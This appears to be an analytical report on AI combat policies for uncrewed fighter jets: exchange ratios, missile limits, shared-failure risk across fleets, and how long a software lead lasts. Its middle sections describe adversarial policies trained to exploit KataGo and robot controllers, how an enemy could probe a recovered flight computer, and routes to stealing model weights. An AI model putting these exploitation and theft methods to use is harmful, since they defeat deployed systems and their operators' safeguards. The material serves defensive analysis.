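Stillion and Perdue use JV 44, a German unit of 1945, as an extreme example of good pilots in good aircraft. It flew the Me 262, a jet about 24 per cent faster than the American escort fighters, and about half of its 50 or so pilots were aces. They write that in two days of combat the unit flew 92 sorties against some 1,100 by American escort fighters, shot down 22 aircraft and lost 29. They multiply its exchange ratio of 0.76 by the 12-to-1 odds against it to get a quality advantage of about 9 to 1. Under the square law, that advantage would let the unit break even against only about three times its number (√9.1 ≈ 3).

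The dates and totals seem to fit another Me 262 unit, JG 7, better than JV 44, so the figures are probably better evidence about the jet than about a squadron of aces. They still show a large advantage in quality losing to much larger numbers.

The US Navy's Topgun school copied skill through people, which is slower than copying software. From 1969 it trained selected crews in air combat and sent them back to teach their squadrons. By the usual count, the Navy destroyed about 2.4 North Vietnamese aircraft for each of its own lost before the school opened, and about 12 afterwards. The Air Force had long had its own weapons school but did not overhaul its air-combat training in the same way, and its ratio stayed near 2.

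The Navy's fivefold improvement may not have come from its short course, which weakens it as evidence that skill can spread and win battles. The Navy scored only about two dozen victories in the later period, so two more losses could have halved its ratio of victories to losses. Missiles were also changing, and according to Stillion, the share of American air-to-air missiles that hit rose from 11 per cent in 1965–68 to 15 per cent in 1972–73. The Navy and the Air Force used different versions of the Sidewinder missile and flew over different parts of North Vietnam, and the enemy pilots may have changed during the long pause in the bombing.

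The Air Force had at least one advantage over the Navy. Some of its jets carried Combat Tree, which could identify enemy aircraft up to 110 kilometres away by picking up signals from their own identification devices. The Air Force's ratio still did not improve much, which makes it more likely that training explains a good part of the Navy's improvement. The fivefold figure is probably too high an estimate of the effect of training alone.

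Better equipment had an even larger effect in 1991. American and allied pilots shot down 33 Iraqi aircraft and lost one, compared with an American ratio of about 2 to 1 in Vietnam. They had trained much more realistically than the Vietnam crews, but Stillion's figures imply that only four or five of the 33 engagements involved much manoeuvring. In 27 of the 33, a radar aircraft found and identified the target before the fighters did. The US Air Force's missiles hit 54 per cent of the time.

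A combat policy might add to the advantage by using such information faster than a pilot. Stillion cites a 2005 RAND study in which pilots more than doubled their kill ratio in simulated combat when they had a data link as well as voice radio. But if the enemy destroys the radar aircraft or jams the links, pilots and policies both lose much of that benefit.

### Running out of missiles

However good its policy, a force that relies on missiles cannot destroy more aircraft than it has missiles, barring a lucky double hit. The expected number of kills is at most

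N × m × p

where N is the number of aircraft, m the missiles each one carries and p the chance that a missile hits. Four uncrewed jets with two missiles each could expect four kills if half their missiles hit. A policy that chose its shots well enough to raise p to 75 per cent would expect six, and a perfect one eight.

A hundred such jets would carry 200 missiles. If each missile had a 50 per cent chance of a kill, the jets could expect at most 100 kills, even if they all survived long enough to fire every missile. They couldn't defeat the 150 enemies in the table, although the linear law predicts that they would win with 25 jets left.

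Stillion and Perdue explored this limit in their 2008 briefing with an imaginary battle over Taiwan in 2020. Six American F-22s, the most that could stay on patrol from Guam, face 72 Chinese Flankers, which are large Russian-designed fighters. The F-22s carry 48 missiles and the Flankers 912. They assume that every American missile hits and that no Chinese missile hits an F-22, so no pilot, human or machine, could do better with the same weapons.

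The F-22s destroy 48 Flankers and have nothing left to fire. The other 24 Flankers fly on and shoot down six tankers, two radar aircraft, four patrol aircraft and two large surveillance drones. If those 14 losses count, the exchange ratio is 3.4 to 1. China controls the air over Taiwan, at least for a while, without shooting down any F-22s. The scenario later drew attention to the idea of a "missile truck", an aircraft that brings extra missiles to the fight (Walker, 2014, *Is a "Missile Truck" the Solution to One of the Scariest Wargames Ever?*).

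With less generous assumptions, the result is much worse for the Americans. If half of their long-range missiles hit and one in ten of China's do, the Americans lose all six F-22s and shoot down 18 Flankers. By 2008, American forces had fired 17 AIM-120s in combat for ten kills, a rate of 59 per cent. For shots from beyond visual range, the rate was only 46 per cent. Most of those targets were easy. Some were fleeing or had broken radars, and none was known to have used jamming.

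A missile's success rate can also change quickly for reasons that have little to do with the pilot. Stillion and Perdue report that 73 per cent of the Sidewinders Britain fired in the 1982 Falklands War scored kills. Other countries responded with better flares, and Stillion and Perdue put the rate for American Sidewinders in the Gulf War at only 23 per cent. Stillion's later figure for the US Air Force alone is 67 per cent, so the size of the fall depends heavily on which shots one counts.

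Cheap uncrewed aircraft could tighten the limit. Stillion and Perdue note that China could send "robo-fighters" ahead of its main force to use up American missiles. Their combat software would only need to be good enough that the defenders could not safely ignore the aircraft.

### Bases, tankers and warning aircraft

The imaginary battle begins with only six F-22s because their base is so far away. Stillion and Perdue assumed that the United States had 120 F-22s on Guam, about 2,900 kilometres from the Taiwan Strait. From there, they could fly at most about 138 sorties a day and would need 69 tanker aircraft. With free use of bases in Japan and two aircraft carriers, the United States could keep 26 fighters on patrol instead of six. Under the square law, and ignoring differences between the aircraft, that increase would have the same effect as making each of the six about 19 times as effective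 ((26/6)² ≈ 19).

The nearer bases are also easier to attack. The US Air Force had one base within 930 kilometres of the strait, at Kadena in Japan, while China had 27. By the briefing's estimate, 34 ballistic missiles carrying bomblets could cover all of Kadena's parking areas and destroy, damage or strand 75 per cent of its aircraft. A copied policy is no use to a jet destroyed before take-off, but the policy would survive and could fly a replacement.

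Later RAND studies reached similar conclusions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, RAND warned in one study that the air war for Taiwan might be over before much of the American and Taiwanese force had "even fired a shot", and suggested in another that attacking China's aircraft on the ground might be the best way to defeat its air force. These studies describe the forces of their time and those expected by 2015 or 2020, so their numbers are out of date. But aircraft still need somewhere to land, and most uncrewed jets still need fuel, weapons and ground crews.

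Software doesn't need rest, so it would ease one limit on flying. For peacetime flying before a war, the 2008 briefing assumed 1.25 crews per fighter and a maximum of 125 flying hours per crew each month, or about five hours a day for each aircraft. An uncrewed jet could take off again as soon as ground crews had refuelled, rearmed and checked it. But fuel would also have limited flying from Guam, because the F-22s and their tankers would have burned about 2.6 million gallons a day and the pipeline to the base could deliver only 2.2 million.

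## When every aircraft has the same weakness

An air force that copies one policy into every jet also copies the policy's mistakes, so one mistake can put the whole fleet out of action at once. Lanchester's equations don't account for this kind of shared failure, because they assume that an air force loses its aircraft one at a time.

### The same average, a different worst case

Suppose 100 aircraft enter a situation in which each has a 5 per cent chance of responding so badly that it drops out of the fight. If the failures are independent, about five drop out. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 2.2, so the number is usually between three and seven and exceeds ten only about 1 per cent of the time.

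If the aircraft share one policy, the 5 per cent may instead be the chance that the policy has a fault in that situation. In that case the expected loss is still five aircraft, but there is a 95 per cent chance that none fails and a 5 per cent chance that all 100 do.

The difference matters because losing enough aircraft at once can change who wins a battle. Under Lanchester's square law, 100 aircraft that are each twice as effective as the enemy's would beat 100 enemy aircraft with 71 left. If five dropped out beforehand, the rest would still win with 63 left. The fleet would lose only if at least 30 dropped out, which almost never happens when failures are independent. A shared fault gives the better side a 5 per cent chance of losing the battle and every aircraft in it.

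Human squadrons share mistakes too. India's Rafale pilots, for example, apparently all underestimated the range of Pakistan's missiles. But a human pilot who hears that a colleague was hit from farther away than expected can turn back, whereas an AI pilot will carry on unless its training prepared it for that kind of news.

The 5 per cent figure also holds only if the situation that triggers the fault arises by chance. An enemy who has found the fault can create that situation deliberately, and can wait for an important battle to do it.

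### An opponent trained to find the fault

The best evidence that very strong policies contain such faults comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to exploit one particular policy's weaknesses. Their target was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play and plays better than any human.

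The researchers froze KataGo's weights and had the adversary play against it repeatedly, learning only from its own moves. The adversary could not read KataGo's weights, but it could run a copy to see how KataGo would respond to any position. The adversary started with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones that looked further ahead.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to end games too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games against a version that did not look ahead, and its training took 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule against ending early, the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and its training took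 about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. The adversary that beat it loses to human amateurs, so a policy can evidently beat every strong opponent in testing and still lose to a weak one.

Looking further ahead helped KataGo only a little. It still lost 36 of 50 games when it examined 10 million positions per move. That would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and a jet has only a fraction of a second to decide.

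Browne and colleagues cite this work as a warning about combat software, but they wrongly write that amateur players beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of matches. Those wins belonged to a trained program, which itself lost to amateurs. The mistake makes the weakness look easier to find than it was, since the search took about 2,200 days of graphics-processor time, split among many processors.

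Exploiting the weakness was much easier than finding it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 per cent of the time, without help from a computer. If combat policies have similar weaknesses, an enemy might need a laboratory to find one but could teach ordinary pilots how to exploit it in a briefing.

### Patches that did not last

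KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The adversary then won none of its 50 games against a retrained version. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of games against that same version, even when KataGo looked further ahead.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three stronger defences, and newly trained adversaries beat all of them. The first was to train on many more of these positions, as later versions of KataGo had done. For the second, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo learned to stop it. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame.

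| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, to December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version won only 4 per cent when that version examined 4,096 positions per move. A different adversary, however, did much better at an even higher number of positions. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People find the variations about equally easy to stop, but KataGo seems to have learned to stop particular rings rather than rings in general.

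In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. An air force that notices a new attack could therefore probably train its AI pilots to stop it using less computing than the enemy needed to find it, but the enemy may already have found another.

Other games give mixed evidence. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that opponents trained to exploit its agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, had more and more difficulty as the agent's self-play continued. But *FightLadder* (2024) found that in the video game Street Fighter, policies that a trained opponent could not exploit were hard to produce with existing methods. Air combat combines hidden information, as in Liar's Poker, with fast movement, as in Street Fighter, so neither game is clearly the better guide.

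### Robots and small drones

Learned controllers for robots have similar weaknesses. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary to upset a four-legged robot with small errors in its sense of balance, awkward steering commands and, in simulation, pushes. The adversary could topple the robot even on flat ground, although the walking policy had performed well in an underground DARPA contest.

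In a simpler simulated test, the adversary could at first push the robot sideways in only one direction. The researchers retrained the robot to withstand those pushes. A new adversary that could push either way then knocked it over, mainly by pushing in the direction the retraining had left out.

Shi and colleagues warn that too much training of this kind makes a robot overcautious, and *Keep on Going* (2025) describes a similar problem in humanoid robots. A combat policy with the same problem might avoid fights it would have won.

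The closest recent comparison with air combat involves two drones of about 40 grams each, one chasing the other. In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of choosing training opponents. Each method produced a pursuer and an evader, which were then tested against the final policies from the other two methods. A method's score was the lower of its pursuer's and evader's win rates, so it had to do well in both roles to score well.

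Drones trained against only the latest opponent scored 0.27. Those trained equally against a collection of past opponents scored 0.40, and extra practice against the hardest ones raised that to 0.59. When the drones started from more varied positions, the scores fell to 0.15, 0.19 and 0.44. Each training run took 1.3 billion steps, equivalent to about ten months of flying at 50 decisions a second.

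The researchers also made 42 flights with real drones, without retraining the policies. Cameras in the room gave each drone the other's position. Training against a varied set of opponents clearly produced a sturdier policy, but even the best one often lost to opponents that had not trained specifically to exploit it.

### What an enemy can learn from one aircraft

In June 1942 a Japanese Zero fighter crash-landed on Akutan, an island off Alaska. The US Navy recovered and repaired it. Test flights showed that it rolled slowly at high speed and that its engine cut out when the pilot pushed the nose down sharply. Other Zeros of that model had the same faults, so the findings from one aircraft helped American pilots fight the rest.

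If every aircraft flies a copy of the same policy, an enemy could learn the pilot's weaknesses as well as the aircraft's from a wreck. Training the KataGo adversary required only the ability to run its victim, so an enemy that recovered a working flight computer might find weaknesses the same way in a simulator. If this took as much computing as it did for KataGo, 1,000 graphics processors of the type Wang and colleagues used could finish in a little over two days. That is less than the 5.5 days in the fast update budget, so the hard part would be getting a working copy of the policy.

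Designers can make the weights harder to steal by encrypting them and keeping the key in memory that is erased when the power fails. But a brief electrical fault in flight might also erase the key and leave the jet without its policy.

An enemy that has not recovered a wreck can still watch the fleet on patrol, in exercises and in battle. Suppose it sees 100 human pilots respond to a missile from the right, and 60 of them break left. If it plans for a left turn next time, it will still be wrong about four times in ten. If the 100 jets run one policy that always breaks left in that situation, one clear observation is enough to predict how all of them will respond until the next update.

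In practice the enemy would need more than one observation, because no two situations are identical and because it would see the jet's turn but not the sensor data that caused it. Designers could also have the policy choose at random between responses that are about equally good.

The enemy might learn of the weakness by finding it in its own software first. Without retraining, the adversary trained against KataGo won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and should not win any such games. Human players later used the ring attack against several Go programs. Two air forces that train their software by self-play in similar simulators could therefore have the same weakness without knowing it.

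Software that identifies targets can also be fooled. Browne and colleagues cite research in which slight changes to radar images made programs misidentify military vehicles up to 64 per cent of the time, even though the attackers did not know how the programs worked. They describe US Marines who got past a DARPA surveillance system by somersaulting, holding branches or walking inside a cardboard box.

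Attacking an air force would still be harder than attacking KataGo. A Go program can lose thousands of games while searching for a trick, and the losses use up only computing time. An enemy that tests a trick on real aircraft may lose some of its own, and one that tests in a simulator also faces a sim-to-real gap.

### Faults in civilian fleets

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sends files to its customers' computers to help them recognise new kinds of attack quickly. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

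The fault had been there since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software expected 21 pieces of data and another supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software never tried to read it. The software passed a stress test, and four releases in March and April worked normally. The first file that needed the missing value caused the crash. A combat policy could have a similarly clean record only because nobody had yet put it in a situation that exposed its fault.

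The repair spread much more slowly than the fault. People had to fix each computer by hand unless their organisation could automate the work, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

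Waymo's driverless taxis are a closer match for a fleet of uncrewed jets. On 18 May 2026, seven of them drove into motorway lanes closed for construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers 3,871 vehicles and estimates that all of them had the defect. Waymo restricted motorway driving on 19 May and finished updating the fleet six weeks later, on 29 June.

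Only seven of those 3,871 cars went wrong that day, because the others did not encounter the same conditions. Road crews do not try to confuse Waymo's software, but an enemy would look for situations that confuse the jets' software and, if it found one, try to put every jet in it.

Waymo can also correct its fleet quickly when it only has to forbid something. On 20 April 2026, one of its empty taxis drove into floodwater on a fast road. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report on 6 May. An air force could similarly order its jets to avoid a situation they handle badly, but the enemy may be able to force them into it.

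A quick fix may also fail. In November 2025 Waymo updated its software because its taxis sometimes drove past stopped school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that month after the update.

### Several policies in one fleet

An air force could limit shared failure by giving different policies to different aircraft. In the earlier example, 100 aircraft fight 100 enemies that are half as effective. The table shows the 100 aircraft's chance of defeat under the square law if each policy has an independent 5 per cent chance of a fault that removes every aircraft using it before the battle.

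| Policies in the fleet | Chance that at least one fails | Chance of losing the battle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 1.2% |

Two policies are worse than one here, because losing either half of the fleet would lose the battle, so there are two ways to lose instead of one. With four policies, the fleet can lose a quarter of its aircraft and still win with 25 left. Going from four policies to ten helps very little.

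The other policies also have to be good. If one policy made an aircraft twice as effective as the enemy's but the other three made it only 1.6 times as effective, a fault in any of the four would lose the battle. The chance of defeat would be 18.5 per cent, much higher than with the best policy alone. Each policy needs its own retraining, testing and approval, and aircraft with different habits may find it harder to work together.

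The most doubtful part of this calculation is the assumption that faults are independent. Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network and still found the ring weakness, so they suspected that self-play training caused it. Buying different jets wouldn't be enough either, because they could all run the same policy. Sun used one set of weights to fly five types of simulated aircraft. To get policies that fail in different ways, an air force would probably need suppliers that use different training methods and simulators. The US Air Force's plan to rely mainly on one software supplier for its first CCAs would make this harder.

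Loading several policies into each jet would let it change tactics without waiting for new weights, and could also make the fleet harder to exploit. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) describes a drone that switches among policies trained to resist different amounts of interference. An enemy would have to prepare for all of them, but every aircraft would run the same switching software, which could have a fault of its own.

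### Staged release, limits and quick correction

CrowdStrike already released its main program in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It did neither with the files meant for quick responses to new threats, and one of those files caused the crash. Afterwards it began sending each new file to a small group of computers first and then to larger groups, waiting after each step and keeping a way to restore the old file.

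An air force could do the same, but only obvious faults would show up quickly. If five jets each flew ten times with a new policy, a fault that occurs in one flight out of 100 would have about a 40 per cent chance of appearing (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). A weakness that only a clever enemy can trigger would probably not appear. Meanwhile the other 95 jets would be fighting with the old policy, which the enemy may already know how to beat.

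Ordinary code can also place limits on what a policy may do, such as a minimum height, a boundary it must not cross or a ban on firing at aircraft that identify themselves as friendly. These limits hold even if the policy has an undiscovered fault. However, they don't prevent bad tactics that stay within them, and they rule out some good ones. A jet that may never fly below 300 metres will have trouble with an enemy that does, and since every jet has the same limit, an enemy that discovers it can use it against the whole fleet.

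Quick correction limits how long a weakness lasts. It works best against a trick the air force has already seen, the kind of attack that KataGo learned to stop with little effort. Going back to an earlier version is the fastest correction and would cure a fault introduced by the latest update, but it may not help against an enemy's new trick. In the nine-round experiment, adversaries trained against the latest version of KataGo could usually beat the older versions too.

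A person may notice the problem before any of these safeguards detects it. Beginners can easily learn to stop the ring attack that beat KataGo. Similarly, a pilot directing four uncrewed jets might see that the same trick is defeating all of them and, if the radio link still works, order them to switch policies or leave.

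## How long a software lead would last

A lead in combat software lasts from when one side fields a better policy until its rival fields an effective answer. The answer may be an equally good policy, or a tactic or weapon that makes the better policy less useful. If the answer is mostly software, the lead would probably last weeks or a few months. It can last much longer if the rival first has to build aircraft and missiles or train people.

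### Ahead a third of the time

Suppose one air force fields a better policy every 30 days, and its rival needs 10 days to counter each one. The first air force is then ahead for 10 days in every 30, or a third of the time. More generally, if updates come every U days and the response takes R days, the leader is ahead R/U of the time, provided R is no greater than U.

If the rival's response time (R) is longer than the interval between the leader's updates (U), the leader is always ahead, and the rival has an average of R/U updates still to answer.

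| Rival's response time | Share of the time the leader is ahead | Average number of unanswered updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 33% | 0.33 |
| 20 days | 67% | 0.67 |
| 30 days | 100% | 1 |
| 60 days | 100% | 2 |
| 90 days | 100% | 3 |

Once a response takes more than 30 days, further delay increases the size of the lead rather than how often it occurs. If each unanswered update raised the leader's exchange ratio by 10 per cent, three would raise it by about a third (1.1³ ≈ 1.33).

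The last two rows assume that the rival can work on several answers at once. A rival with one team that needs 60 days per answer would complete six in a year while the leader issued twelve policies, so it would fall further behind. Even if the team always worked on the newest policy, the leader would have issued two more by the time the answer was ready. The rival's best hope would be to find a weakness that survives several updates, like KataGo's weakness to the ring attack.

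If a leader updated its software every 30 days, a rival that always needed 5.5 days to update, the invented figure for an easy fix, would be behind only 18 per cent of the time. A rival that always needed 145 days, the invented figure for a hard fix, would be almost five updates behind.

The rival will also update its software. If both sides update every 30 days, half a cycle apart, and each takes 10 days to respond to the other's update, each is ahead a third of the time and neither is ahead for the remaining third.

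Even a short lead could matter if it came at the right moment. The air campaign against Iraq in 1991 lasted 43 days, so a 10-day lead would have covered almost a quarter of it. An air force might therefore save its best policy for the start of a war, because a rival can't begin to counter a tactic it has never seen. But the policy would then face a real enemy for the first time when a fault would do the most harm.

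### Training, open code and lost fights

A rival can train its own policy without copying anything. Selmonaj and colleagues trained theirs on a single computer, so a lack of computing power will not stop a state that can afford fighters. Two air forces that use the same published methods may also find the same improvement at about the same time.

A rival trying to catch up can download much of what it needs for free, including a simulator, scripted opponents and connections to standard training programs. BVR Sim, the simulator in which Sun moved one policy between five fighters, is open source. It includes flight models of the American F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22 and versions of the AIM-120 missile. Its second author works at China's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. The BVR Sim paper compares the simulator with three other open-source air combat simulators.

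But a rival cannot learn the real range of an enemy's missile from free code. The paper describes its own missile test as a sanity check, not a validation of a real weapon. The rival would have to replace the public estimates with its own intelligence.

Byrnes wanted uncrewed fighters to be built with off-the-shelf hardware and common standards, like IBM-compatible computers, because this would cut costs and speed up development. Anyone else who adopted the standards would get the same benefits.

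The leader also loses part of its lead by using it, because each fight gives the rival a chance to record the new tactics and learn from them. Copying the software across a fleet speeds this up. If every jet runs the same policy and a new tactic wins 20 fights on its first day, the losing side may have up to 20 recordings of it by evening. A trick invented by one human pilot might take months to appear that often.

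### Stealing the weights

A rival could also steal the policy. RAND (2024) listed 38 ways to steal the weights of an advanced AI model, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to an armed break-in. One tool, a USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device, costs $180. RAND also defined five levels of security, the highest meant to stop the best-funded state attackers. The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, guessed that most leading AI companies were only at about the second or third level.

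RAND assumed that the size of terabyte-scale models makes their theft easier to notice. A one-terabyte model is 25,000 times the size of a 40-megabyte combat policy. A thief could carry the policy out on almost any device, and sending it over a network would cause no noticeable jump in traffic. However, an air force can keep a combat policy off the internet, whereas RAND assumed that most models have to be available online. The air force can't keep the policy in one building, because every jet carries a copy and the enemy may recover a wreck.

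A stolen policy would be of limited use in the rival's own aircraft, because it would have learned to fight with different flight controls, radars and missiles. The rival would gain more by training an adversarial policy against it, as researchers did with the Go program KataGo. Theft would thus shorten the rival's response time even if the rival never flew the stolen policy.

A rival that steals the leader's combat software would have to keep stealing it. If the leader updates every 30 days and the rival takes 20 days after each update to steal the new version and train against it, the leader will replace that version 10 days later.

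Stealing the techniques used to produce a model can be more valuable than stealing its weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work on weights to these techniques. They point out that a thief can run stolen weights immediately, but can apply a stolen technique to successive generations of models. The thief still needs the computers, data and engineers to use it. Some techniques give an advantage for only weeks, others for years.

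Techniques are also harder to guard. A good one may fit into a few sentences, so an engineer could give it away in conversation. The study lists 44 ways to steal techniques, and the experts it consulted thought the ones that rely on people rather than hacking were highly feasible even for weak attackers.

The strictest secrecy measures limit access to information and restrict researchers' travel and conversations, which can slow the leader's own work. If secrecy lengthened the rival's response time from 10 days to 20 and the leader's update interval from 30 days to 60, the leader would still be ahead only a third of the time.

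### The German lead of 1915–16

A rival can also change the fight so that the leader's skill matters less. The classic example is the first real lead in fighter aircraft. In 1915 the easiest way for a pilot to aim a machine gun was to point the whole aircraft, but the propeller was in the way. The French pilot Roland Garros fixed steel wedges to his propeller to deflect the bullets that hit it. The Germans captured him and his aircraft on 18 April.

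The team of aircraft maker Anthony Fokker soon produced a better device, a gear that let the gun fire only when no propeller blade was in front of it. The German pilot Kurt Wintgens probably scored the first victory with it on 1 July, ten weeks after Garros's capture. Others in Germany had worked on the idea before the war, so Fokker did not have to start from nothing.

Germany had few of these Fokker monoplanes, and they were not especially fast, but Allied crews had no good way to counter them. By January 1916, British headquarters required at least three escorts for every reconnaissance aircraft. One superior feature had reduced what the whole British force could do, because each reconnaissance flight now needed at least four aircraft.

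The first effective countermeasures reached the front in January and February 1916, about seven months after Wintgens's victory, and none of them was a copy of the gear. Britain's F.E.2b and D.H.2 had the propeller behind the pilot, so the gun could fire forward unobstructed. France's Nieuport 11 carried its gun on the upper wing, above the propeller. By the start of the Battle of the Somme in July, the Allies had the advantage in the air.

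The Allies kept their 1916 lead in fighter aircraft for only a few months. New German Albatros fighters arrived that September, and in April 1917 Britain lost about 245 aircraft. Better British fighters then took the lead back. Each lead lasted between a few months and a year, about the time it took to design an aircraft and build it in numbers.

A software lead could end in the same way. If a policy were unbeatable in a dogfight, the rival could fire from farther away, jam the aircraft's links or attack their airfields. Russia recently made a similar change when Ukraine began to use small interceptor drones against its attack drones. It went back to flying the attack drones low, according to RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences*. Ground clutter makes it much harder to guide an interceptor at low altitude, so some of what Ukraine had learned at higher altitudes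 no longer applied.

### Two theories of how military advantages spread

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that how quickly a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. He called this adoption-capacity theory. Innovations that need little of either should spread fast, while those that need a great deal of both, such as aircraft carriers, should stay with a few states for a long time. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required less reorganisation, so money was the main obstacle.

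He judged an organisation's ability to change partly by whether it experiments, how broadly it defines its main task and how old it is. Older organisations have had more time to form groups that can block change.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become so complex that imitating them is far harder than it was a century ago, even with stolen designs. Britain completed the revolutionary battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service about 12 years after the American F-22 and at first relied on Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli thought it still fell short, despite extensive Chinese spying. Much of the necessary knowledge lies in the habits of experienced engineers and factories, which a spy can't copy from a drawing.

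Horowitz's theory fits combat policies better. A rival that steals a policy's weights gets the skill of flying the fight, whereas one that steals a drawing of an engine still has to learn how to make it. Training a rival policy also costs little. The organisational change is harder, because an air force run by pilots has to trust the software, change its tactics to suit it and approve new versions quickly. Byrnes complained in 2014 that the US Air Force seemed sceptical of autonomous air combat.

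Gilli and Gilli are more persuasive about everything around the policy, such as the engine, the radar, the missile and the test ranges that supply measurements for the simulator. But their main example is now dated. Newer J-20s have Chinese engines, and the range of China's PL-15 missile apparently surprised Indian pilots in May 2025. China took a long time to catch up in these areas, but it did so despite their complexity.

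Ukraine is good evidence of how much organisation matters. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, describes how frontline units keep their own workshops and modify their own drones. Engineers hear directly from users, and units share successful changes through personal contacts and messaging groups. As a result, he says, experience at the front sometimes leads to new equipment within days. In the United States, by contrast, contractors often control the software and repair data, so the people who use the equipment may not be allowed to change it.

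*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ukraine's biggest lesson was to start training people early, because nobody can shorten the training cycle. A combat policy would avoid this problem for pilots, but the engineers, analysts and ground crews who keep the update cycle going would still take time to train.

### Weeks for a frequency, months for a jet

The war in Ukraine also gives the best current evidence on how quickly each side responds to the other. It mostly involves cheap drones, so it is a better guide to the speed of adaptation than to air combat. Samuel Bendett, an American analyst of military drones, estimated in 2025 that new drones and new defences appeared every two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, an American policy institute. If the leader updated its software every 30 days, a rival that took two weeks to match each update would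 be behind 47 per cent of the time, and one that took three months would be three updates behind.

The quickest changes are in radio and software. In 2023 most small drones used frequencies near 868 or 915 megahertz. Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study based on 38 interviews, that operators then moved to other frequencies to escape jamming, and by 2025 were using anything from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Jammers now have to cover a much wider range, and Ukraine and Russia do not have enough of them to do so along the front.

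Jamming can also ruin a weapon that worked well. Kostiuk and colleagues report that the accuracy of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, although the shells had not changed.

Some countermeasures need new parts but not a new aircraft. From October 2025, Russia used thick fog to hide its vehicles from drones with ordinary cameras, and its forces broke into the city of Pokrovsk. Ukraine fitted many more drones with thermal cameras, which can see through fog. CEPA reports that Russia's average gains peaked at about 70 square kilometres a day in early December and fell to about 10 by the end of the month. By this account, the advantage lasted roughly two months, though the cameras may not explain the whole fall.

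An inventor can even lose its lead to an imitator that produces more. In 2022, Ukraine began experimenting with drones that cannot be jammed because they are controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable. It struggled to make many of them, and Russia copied the idea and began large-scale production in November 2024.

Russia's jet-powered attack drones show how long a lead can last when countering it requires new hardware. Ukraine's interception rate against the older, propeller-driven type peaked at about 95 per cent, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Those drones fly at less than 200 kilometres per hour. The jet-powered ones fly at up to 500, and Russia launched about 450 of them in June 2026 and 2,850 in August, according to Ukrainian military data reported in Reuters' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's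 jet-powered drone attacks*.

In early July, Ukraine tested new interceptors meant to catch them. Many were hard to control at speeds that sometimes passed 400 kilometres per hour, and some crashed. More than 60 companies were working on the problem by September, but only a few had shown results.

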